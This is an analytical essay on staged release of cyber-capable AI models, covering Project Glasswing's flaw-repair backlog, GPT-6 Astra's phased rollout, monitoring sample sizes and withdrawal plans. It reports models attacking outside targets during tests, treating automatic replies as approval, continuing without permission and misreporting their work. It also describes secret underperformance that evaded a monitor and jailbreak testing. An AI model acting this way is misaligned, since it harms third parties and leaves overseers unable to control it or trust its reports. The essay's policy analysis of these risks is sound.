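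Having an outside body choose who gets access first would reduce the influence of revenue, but a national institute could still favour its own country, and reviewing thousands of applicants would take time. A workable alternative is for the body to set the criteria, audit a sample of decisions and hear appeals, while the developer handles ordinary applications. Urgent defensive work would then not have to wait for a public agency, and developers would know that someone might examine their choices.

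### Leaks from a small group

Careful selection can't guarantee that access stays within the group. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, and that these chances are independent. With n organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That comes to about 39% for 50 organisations and more than 99% for 500. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer that admits more users also needs faster detection. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so it should assume that some accounts will fall into the wrong hands.

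Public evidence of leaks is weak. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*, an article from a minor outlet called The AI Track, mentions that Anthropic was investigating reported unauthorised access to Claude Mythos through a third-party vendor's environment. An investigation does not prove that outsiders used the model, but the route is plausible because an approved company's contractors may have worse security than the company. Developers should check which contractors can reach the model before they approve a customer.

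Leaked access to a hosted model is less serious than leaked weights, so the risk of a leak is a reason to limit and closely monitor each account, but not enough by itself to reject trusted access. Approved networks and hardware keys help against thieves but do little against a dishonest employee, who already has the right computer and key, so the developer also has to look for unusual targets or volumes of use.

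### How outsiders can judge the selection

Unpublished criteria are a warning sign because nobody can tell whether the developer is applying a consistent rule or doing favours. Observers can also compare the first users with the developer's largest customers. OpenAI states that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak, but revenue could still influence who goes first. If volunteer maintainers and small water companies wait months while major customers get access immediately, the developer should have to explain how that order serves safety.

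A large programme with no revoked accounts also deserves suspicion. Every applicant may have been honest, but it is at least as likely that the developer isn't looking hard enough or doesn't want to lose customers. OpenAI reported in November that attempts to misuse its models were increasing, including attempts to distil them (train another model on their answers). It could publish how many Daybreak accounts it has suspended, why, and how long each abuse went undetected, without naming anyone or revealing how its monitoring works.

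## Using the interval: repairs, guidance and rules of use

Giving defenders a model first lowers risk only if they finish useful work before attackers get a similar one. The best-documented attempt at this is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software.

### Project Glasswing, April to June 2026

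Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

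Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into working attacks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's test on Firefox browser flaws that Mozilla had already repaired. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Willison, a software developer, thought the caution was probably justified, though he observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create publicity. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a tool for transferring data, had already noticed that AI-generated bug reports, once mostly rubbish, were now often correct.

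Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code, and agreed to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

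Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million per organisation if 50 shared it equally. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, which support the people who would have to deal with the flaws the model found. The credits were worth up to 25 times the donation. Partners could also use them to write repairs, but this split suits a period when flaws are hard to find, which stopped being the case within weeks.

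On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* reports that the new entrants included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

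### Why repair set the pace

By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for each step in its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May.

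| Step | Flaws of high or critical severity | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 | 100% |
| Assessed by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 | 28% |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 | 18% |
| Reported to maintainers, estimated | 530 | 9% |
| Patched | 75 | 1% |

Each step's count is not strictly a subset of the previous one, because 175 of the reported flaws went straight to maintainers, at their request, without outside assessment. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them (14%). The share is lower when flaws of every severity are counted. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the totals for the same day, which were 1,596 flaws disclosed in 281 projects and 97 patched. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported a 6% repair rate based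 on these totals.

Both percentages are provisional. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so maintainers had had little time to deal with the newest reports. That average presumably excludes unpatched flaws, so it may rise as maintainers fix the harder ones. Anthropic said it was probably missing some repairs, because projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It also conceded that its reports were adding work to an overloaded system.

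Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, 11 times as many as maintainers had patched. This queue is better evidence than the percentages, because it would not have formed if finding flaws had been the slow step. If maintainers made all 75 repairs in the 45 days since the launch, then at that rate they would need about 25 months to clear the 455 reported but unpatched flaws and the 827 in the queue, even if Mythos Preview found no more. The rate could improve as maintainers worked through the first reports, but it would have to improve a great deal to clear the backlog quickly.

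A model can search thousands of files at once, but each later step needs a person's attention. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Willison noted that Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was already spending hours a day on security reports when the project began.

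Organisations that own their code can repair it much faster. In three weeks, business customers of a separate Anthropic product, Claude Security, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. The number may include many minor flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75. The result still suggests that a developer should give early access to people who can approve repairs themselves, and should pay for help where nobody is available to make them.

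The most dangerous part of repairing a flaw is the time between a patch's release and its installation, because the published patch shows attackers where to look but doesn't protect users until they install it. In mid-October the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, released a four-line patch for a flaw that an Anthropic researcher had reported and that attackers could use remotely without logging in. On 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Someone was already scanning the internet for machines with the flaw.

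Older software adds more work. IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, and a Red Hat manager described fitting the fixes to the older versions that companies run as "the real work" (Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026)). Customers of the two companies' programme receive the adapted patches directly. Everyone else has to wait for the public version, so the same flaw is fixed at different times for different users.

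Anthropic has since put more money into repair. In August it announced a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, the technology news site TNW (2026) reported. The fund offers grants for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating the work and removing whole classes of attack. This is a sensible correction, but it came more than four months after the launch, and the credits cover the use of a model, not maintainers' labour.

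### What the later totals measure

By autumn the published results ranged from very good to very poor, mainly because people were counting different things. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scan had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of them had been rated high or critical so far. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. These are all counts of flaws found, and finding flaws makes an organisation safer only if it repairs them.

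VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, reached a much harsher verdict. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger, which on 2 November listed 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Since 8 September the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes, or about 215 findings a day and one fix every three or four days.

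The gap supports the argument that repair is the bottleneck, but Glasswing has achieved more than the 217 fixes in the ledger, although the headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) might suggest otherwise. The ledger covers Anthropic's open-source scan and leaves out partners' repairs to their own products, such as Mozilla's 271 fixes. It also appears to miss some open-source repairs. In September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes, Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings, a mismatch that VulnCheck itself pointed out. Most of the 37,966 findings are unreviewed candidates, some of which will turn out to be harmless.

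VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real when it has marked more than 1,600 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Most of the discrepancy arises because Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive if the flaw exists, even if it duplicates another or the maintainer decides not to fix it. The rate therefore measures how many reviewed findings describe real flaws, not how many deserve a maintainer's attention.

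In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic had found the same flaw twice. VulnCheck instead reads the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Better evidence for the worry about delay is that, by September, maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The duplicates are a separate problem, because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers, who then had to read about the same flaw more than once.

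VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a reason to doubt the danger, but a successful repair programme would also keep attacks rare. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody found early.

Schneier, a well-known security writer, raised a more basic objection in June: outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for its results (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. Once the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had recorded that flaw on the stated date. This answers Schneier's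 objection for each flaw once it is public, but it does not verify the 129,000 flaws that partners reported in a survey.

### How long an interval can last

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with added safeguards. That was 63 days after the April announcement. Some partners had started several weeks earlier, and those who joined in June had at most a week before the public release.

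The 63-day interval was shorter than the 90 days that researchers, by convention, wait after finding a flaw before publishing it. If a patch comes sooner, they publish about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. With two weeks to write the patch and 45 days to install it, a repair takes 59 days from the day the maintainer receives the report. Only flaws reported in the first four days of the interval could have been patched, and the patches installed, before Fable 5 came out.

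The public release did not necessarily end the time defenders had to prepare, because its safeguards were meant to stop attackers from using the same abilities. The more important date for defenders is when attackers can get an equivalent model without effective safeguards, most likely by downloading open weights. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time before that an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available.

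Toner distinguishes between restricting the best models and restricting a fixed level of ability. The best model at any time is expensive to train, so few organisations can build one and governments can watch them. But the cost of reaching any given level falls quickly, so a permanent ban on, say, models that can attack a power grid would eventually have to cover anyone with a good computer. She therefore prefers to delay the spread of an ability for a limited time and to use that time well. Forecasting the ability earlier or holding back open releases can lengthen this buffer.

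Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why costs fall. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing. The price of hardware determines how much computation the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance p comes out of it:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As both functions improve, the same performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same budget also buys more performance (the performance effect). The richest developers stay ahead and encounter new dangers first, and those dangers spread as more developers reach the same performance.

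Their example of GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how fast training costs fall. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs fall tenfold in 24 months, they halve about every seven months. A developer with half the leader's budget would then trail by about seven months, and one with a tenth of it by two years. But once one well-funded developer publishes its weights, everybody else, including a poor attacker, can skip the cost of training, so the length of the buffer depends on the strongest developer willing to publish.

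Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. AISI puts the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. If those lags are counted from 7 April, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That prediction is not directly comparable with the other estimates because it includes companies that keep their weights private.

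Defenders should plan for the earlier dates. An average lag can hide large differences between abilities, and the nearest competitor was much closer than any of these figures suggest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks too when it had enough tokens. A lag also provides little protection because models improve quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks they can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the leader's, which may be enough against a hospital with old software.

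By these estimates, the buffer for Mythos-level hacking may have ended before thousands of findings were patched. Toner acknowledges that a buffer can be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make, and that several new threats arriving at once would be worse. Her approach also applies only to misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

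### Preparing for flaws that nobody fixes in time

Patching alone isn't enough, because some flaws will outlast any interval. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends staged release because it gives society time to adapt, which means reducing the harm from an ability that has already spread. The paper groups adaptive measures by the stage at which they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence stops the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage after it succeeds.

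For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements that make it easier to catch and prosecute the attackers. Defence includes finding and patching flaws, and remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims, and practice in restarting the grid. Glasswing's published work was almost entirely defence, which was reasonable for a company whose product finds flaws, but governments and the operators of essential services should not treat it as a complete programme.

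Remedies and some basic defences work without anyone needing to know which flaw an attacker will use. In May Anthropic advised organisations to require a second proof of identity at login, keep detailed logs and tighten default settings, because these measures help even if a particular patch arrives late. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular warned organisations to review their patching schedules, because suppliers would soon be sending more fixes than those schedules could handle (Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026)).

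Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Each cycle takes time, and they note that measures against smoking took decades after its dangers were widely understood. They attribute delays partly to poor communication between government, companies and researchers, organisations that lack the money or skills to act, and weak coordination between countries. A longer interval does not remove these obstacles unless somebody works on them.

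### How rules of use mature

Defenders also have to learn to use the new ability themselves. A power company that gains access to a model like Mythos Preview has to decide whether an AI agent may test the system that controls its turbines, and who answers for it if the turbines stop. Rules of use are an organisation's or profession's settled answers to such questions. An illustration for that company might look like this:

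| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised users | Which roles may use the model, and who stands in for them | Four named security engineers |
| Permitted purposes | Which tasks and systems the permission covers | The company's own software, but not a supplier's live systems |
| Human approval | Which steps need a person's consent | The agent may read code freely, but an engineer approves every change |
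| Reporting | Whom to tell, and how quickly | The software's maker, within a day of confirming a flaw |
| Training | What users must know before they start | How to recognise a false finding and shut the agent down |
| Rehearsal | Whether the rules work under pressure | A yearly exercise in which an agent leaves its permitted network |

Writing such a table takes an afternoon. The rules become mature once people follow them without looking them up, staff have practised the difficult cases, and the organisation has corrected the rules after something went wrong. For example, TNW reports that a scanning scheme Anthropic announced in August requires a person to review every patch before anyone applies it. That protects a project as long as the reviewer has time to read the patches. If hundreds arrive each week, the reviewer may start approving them unread, and only experience will show how many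 one person can handle.

These models have strained the well-established 90-day disclosure convention. The convention works because both sides know the deadlines in advance, but it developed when skilled people found flaws one at a time. A volunteer who receives 50 valid reports in a week cannot fix them all in 90 days. Anthropic now considers a flaw's severity and the maintainers' existing workload when it contacts them, which amounts to a new rule about how many reports a project should have to handle.

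Another change has been harder on maintainers. On 8 October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects, after human review of every finding had proved too slow. VulnCheck argues that this moves the checking to the maintainers. Of 34 published reports on curl, the project had assessed 25, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity. One project may not be typical, and maintainers can decline the service, but the result shows why a rule for reporting flaws should specify who checks the reports first.

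Official guidance is hard to produce in intervals this short. At the launch, Anthropic planned to work with security organisations on recommendations for subjects including disclosure, software updates, automated patching and standards for regulated industries. In its May update, it mostly told defenders to patch faster and to follow controls that American and British government agencies had already published, and it said itself that this advice was not new. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to the model only in June, 56 days after the launch and a week before the public release, so it would have had very little time to base guidance on its own experience of the model.

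Binding rules are slower. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act began requiring manufacturers to report certain software flaws on 11 September 2026, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lawmakers adopted the act in 2024, so the timing was a fortunate coincidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that the first government actions on AI are at least a year behind the technology. He was arguing for new laws that his company had proposed, but these dates are consistent with his complaint.

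Organisations can shorten the delay by writing rules for an ability before any model has it. A bank, for example, can decide who may run an AI agent on its payment system before it knows which model the agent will use. Regulators could issue short interim guidance with an expiry date, then revise it when early users report what happened. Including a few regulators and professional bodies among the first users would help, as long as they join at the start of the interval.

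### Tying the end of the interval to the work

Unlike many delayed releases, Glasswing had named partners, a clear task and a reporting date. But Anthropic published no target for repairs. It made general release depend on safeguards for the model, so the interval could end regardless of how many flaws had been fixed. Anthropic published its first results in May, but the public report it had promised within 90 days was due by 6 July, nearly four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

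There is a case for this approach if the safeguards work, because the public model then gives attackers little help, and waiting for volunteers to clear a backlog would deny millions of users its other benefits. The case is weaker if the safeguards are doubtful. On 2 June, a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed sufficiently robust safeguards. When safeguards are that new, the release decision should also depend on the state of the repairs.

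At the start of the interval, a developer could publish a short list of tasks, with the person or organisation responsible for each and a measure of progress. For example, it might plan to widen access once maintainers have patched 80% of the confirmed critical flaws in the 100 most widely used projects and the main suppliers have distributed the patches. The list also needs a deadline for widening access, because a few maintainers may never respond and competitors will not wait. If the deadline arrives before the tasks are finished, the developer should say which ones remain and what will protect users in the meantime.

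An interval is suspect if it has no named tasks, or if its end date matches a product launch and stays fixed however the repairs go. A count of flaws found is a poor substitute for a list of tasks, because it rises even when nobody is fixing anything. A more informative measure is how many users are running repaired software 30, 60 and 90 days after a given group of flaws is reported.

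## Widening access, holding back and withdrawing

After the interval, a developer can widen access by admitting more users, switching on more functions, raising usage limits, or offering versions of the model with different safeguards. New users make requests that the first group didn't. New functions allow new kinds of harm, for example when a model previously restricted to reviewing code is allowed to write working exploits. Higher limits let the model work longer, which can make it more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to seize control of a simulated company network. A limit of a few hours per task would make such an attack harder, although a user could save the model's notes and start again.

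A developer learns most by making one of these changes at a time. If it doubles the number of users and adds a function in the same week, it can't easily tell which change caused a rise in incidents.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards that a public product needs. Mythos 5 has fewer, so it can do work Fable 5 would block, but it is suitable only for users Anthropic has vetted. The public gets the harmless uses early, and Anthropic can later widen access by approving more people for Mythos or relaxing a safeguard on Fable.

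The drawback is that the public version has the same underlying abilities as the restricted one. When OpenAI released a small GPT-2 first, no jailbreak could make it perform like the large one. A universal jailbreak for Fable 5, however, could give an attacker much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos users.

Safeguards can also make a product harder to compare with its rivals. OpenAI noted that the leaderboard results for the later Fable 5.2 exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If a product sometimes switches to a fallback model, buyers need to know how often this happens and how well that model performs.

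Vetting users is not enough to make the less restricted version of a model safe. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI did not intend to attack anyone, so a stricter identity check would not have helped. The less restricted version needs to be isolated and monitored even when nobody doubts its users' intentions.

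### GPT-6 Astra, August to November 2026

OpenAI gave many people quick access to GPT-6 Astra but held back its strongest cyber functions. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, as it had concluded the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions on internal work: isolated test environments, limited network and tool access, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of every agent that used the model.

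OpenAI also staged the release of Astra models to its own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an Astra model had to pass alignment tests, then go through a period of restricted deployment, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI used what it learned to design the monitoring for outside customers.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had it attack a browser without suggesting any ideas. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra broke out of the browser in 29 hours. The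 test copy turned out to lack some protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version.

OpenAI's Critical rating was a cautious judgment based on mixed evidence. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model succeeded against a fully hardened target.

The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the rating. At launch, Astra could review code and write patches, but refused to produce even a demonstration exploit. A small group of testers received the advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to users of Daybreak Blue. But at the end of November, most Blue users still had Astra with its standard safeguards. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) specifies a number of sessions or a rate of incidents for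 deciding when to widen access, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay reflects a failed test, a change of plan or caution.

### Two tests that rank the models in opposite orders

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. For accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests. Monitoring of these accounts covers several conversations together, because an attacker may split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops work that may be unauthorised.

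OpenAI tested refusals with jailbreak prompts written by other AI models. Half came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, so that Astra could not pass just by recognising familiar tricks. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage because, according to the system card, the attackers wrote their prompts to beat earlier models.

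AISI also tested whether models given a hacking task in a simulated environment would attack targets outside the task. Some did so through software supply chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates.

| | OpenAI's jailbreak test | AISI's simulation |
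|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A user who asks for forbidden help | The model itself, during a permitted task |
| Safeguards in the test | Trained refusals only | Cyber classifiers off |
| GPT-6 Astra | Refused 91.5% of requests | Completed an attack in 29.2% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused 59% | Completed an attack in 6.3% |

Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's test and worse in AISI's, and both results can be right. A model may refuse every malicious request and still break into a system because that seems the quickest way to finish an honest user's task. Training it to recognise malicious requests does little to prevent this, because the user hasn't made a malicious request.

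Neither percentage describes the product customers use. OpenAI's classifiers should stop some of the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse, and its standard safeguards should block the attacks AISI saw. Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. AISI's result is still worrying because the model often asked for permission, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

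Clear instructions made Astra much less likely to target outside projects. In earlier AISI tests, which Gooding describes, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when nobody had said whether it could use the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when the researchers prohibited internet use. A developer could therefore require users to list the permitted targets before an agent starts work. Even at the lower rate, a million comparable tasks would produce about 4,000 attempts.

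OpenAI included those earlier results in its system card, so it knew of the tendency when it released the model. It relied on safeguards to contain the tendency. Gooding notes that the monitor runs alongside the model and does not approve each action first, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor stops the task.

### How much a small group can reveal

Limited release is supposed to expose faults that testing missed, but a small group of users will rarely encounter a rare one. If a failure occurs in a fraction q of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one in n sessions is

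1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a release needs about 3/q sessions, where q is the probability of the failure in each session. This is the rule of three that testers use for safeguards. A failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions therefore needs about 300,000 sessions. If each user has ten sessions a week, a group of 1,000 users would take about 30 weeks to reach that number, while a group of 30,000 would take about one week.

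| Users | Sessions in two weeks | Chance of seeing the failure in two weeks | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 18% | 30 weeks |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 86% | 3 weeks |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | More than 99.9% | 2 days |

A fortnight without incident among 1,000 users is weak evidence of safety, because it could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. A product with ten million sessions a day would have about 100 such failures daily. Even OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, with 54,218 tasks, had only a 42% chance of catching a failure this rare. It was large enough to compare how often models had more common problems, with Astra receiving 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73.

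The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. The developer needs 600,000 sessions if monitoring catches half of the failures, and three million if it catches a tenth. The detection rate matters for Astra because its written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to underperform secretly and gave it the strongest instruction to evade monitoring, one component of OpenAI's production monitoring caught only 2.1% of cases. At that rate, the developer would need more than 14 million sessions to see the failure. Ordinary mistakes should be much easier to catch than deliberate concealment, but the developer has to measure how much easier.

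The first users also have to resemble later ones. Use by vetted security teams can show whether an agent strays from its task, but it reveals little about how often criminals will succeed in misusing the model, because the developer has tried to exclude them. More sessions with the same honest users won't fix this, so the developer needs evidence from paid attackers and automated jailbreak searches.

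### Conditions for moving to the next stage

A developer can turn this reasoning into a written rule for widening access that sets how many sessions it must observe, how many incidents it will accept, and how quickly it must be able to respond. The number of sessions depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out. With no failures in 300,000 sessions, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. With one failure, it needs about 474,000 sessions in total to reach the same conclusion, and with two, about 630,000. If it changes the model to fix a fault, it should restart the count, because the earlier sessions used a different model.

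The acceptable rate depends on the size of the next stage and on the response time. If the next stage has S sessions a day and the developer takes T days to detect and stop a failure, the expected number of failures in that time is

q × S × T

If S is one million and q could be as high as one in 100,000, the developer should expect up to ten failures a day. If it will tolerate only one, it has to respond within 2.4 hours.

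OpenAI took longer than that in two real incidents. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that after a training agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about 2.5 hours later. In the example, that delay would allow slightly more than one failure. The attack on Hugging Face began nine days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, and a delay that long would allow about 90 failures. A company can therefore qualify for a larger release by responding faster, even without improving the model.

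These numbers work for harms that a company can survive and correct. For a disaster on the scale of what OpenAI defines as severe harm, even one case is too many, and no limited release could show that the probability is low enough. The developer should instead count near misses, such as an exploit that a classifier blocked at the last moment or an agent that the monitor stopped after it went outside its permitted scope. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a small group can produce enough of them to reveal a trend.

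### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

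In internal tests, GPT-6.1 sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It was more deceptive than its predecessor but less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up on a difficult task. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. Persistence makes a model more useful, but it becomes a problem when the obstacle is a rule the model should follow.

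Press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI but don't identify who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the case. The decision still reflects well on OpenAI, because the company had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It made the decision on the eve of its developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model.

OpenAI planned to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning for later members of the GPT-6 family, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. That is sensible if the faults came from the later stages of training, where a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks and may accidentally reward it for ignoring limits. Anyone judging the next release will therefore need to know whether OpenAI has removed the faults or only made them harder to detect.

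The next release came 50 days later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) connects GPT-6.2 Astra with the model OpenAI had held back, but doesn't say whether the two share a base. The new model's test results were mixed. It omits obstacles from its reports more often, and in early tests it resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions.

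Incomplete reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Releasing GPT-6.2 may be justified if its omissions are less serious, or if it stays within its permitted scope much better than GPT-6.1 did. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard a model must meet, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI lowered it.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI did tighten the conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the company set stricter default limits. It admitted that these limits make the newer model less useful for permitted security work. A developer can therefore widen access to a more capable model while restricting access to a particular function.

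### Withdrawing a model

New evidence can undermine a release decision months after the release. Irregular had found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Then in December, three months after Astra's launch, AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, which has strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while Sol always failed.

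In the newer test, AISI had disabled the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is a good reason to retest the safeguards on the public version of Astra and to review who can use the models with fewer safeguards, but it isn't enough to justify withdrawing the public version.

A developer should decide in advance which events will make it reduce access, and by how much. For a hosted model, a plan might look like this:

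| Trigger | Response | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One customer breaks the rules | Suspend the account | That customer |
| A jailbreak defeats one safeguard | Switch off the affected function until the repair works | Everyone who uses the function |
| Incidents exceed the written limit | Return to the previous stage | Users admitted since then |
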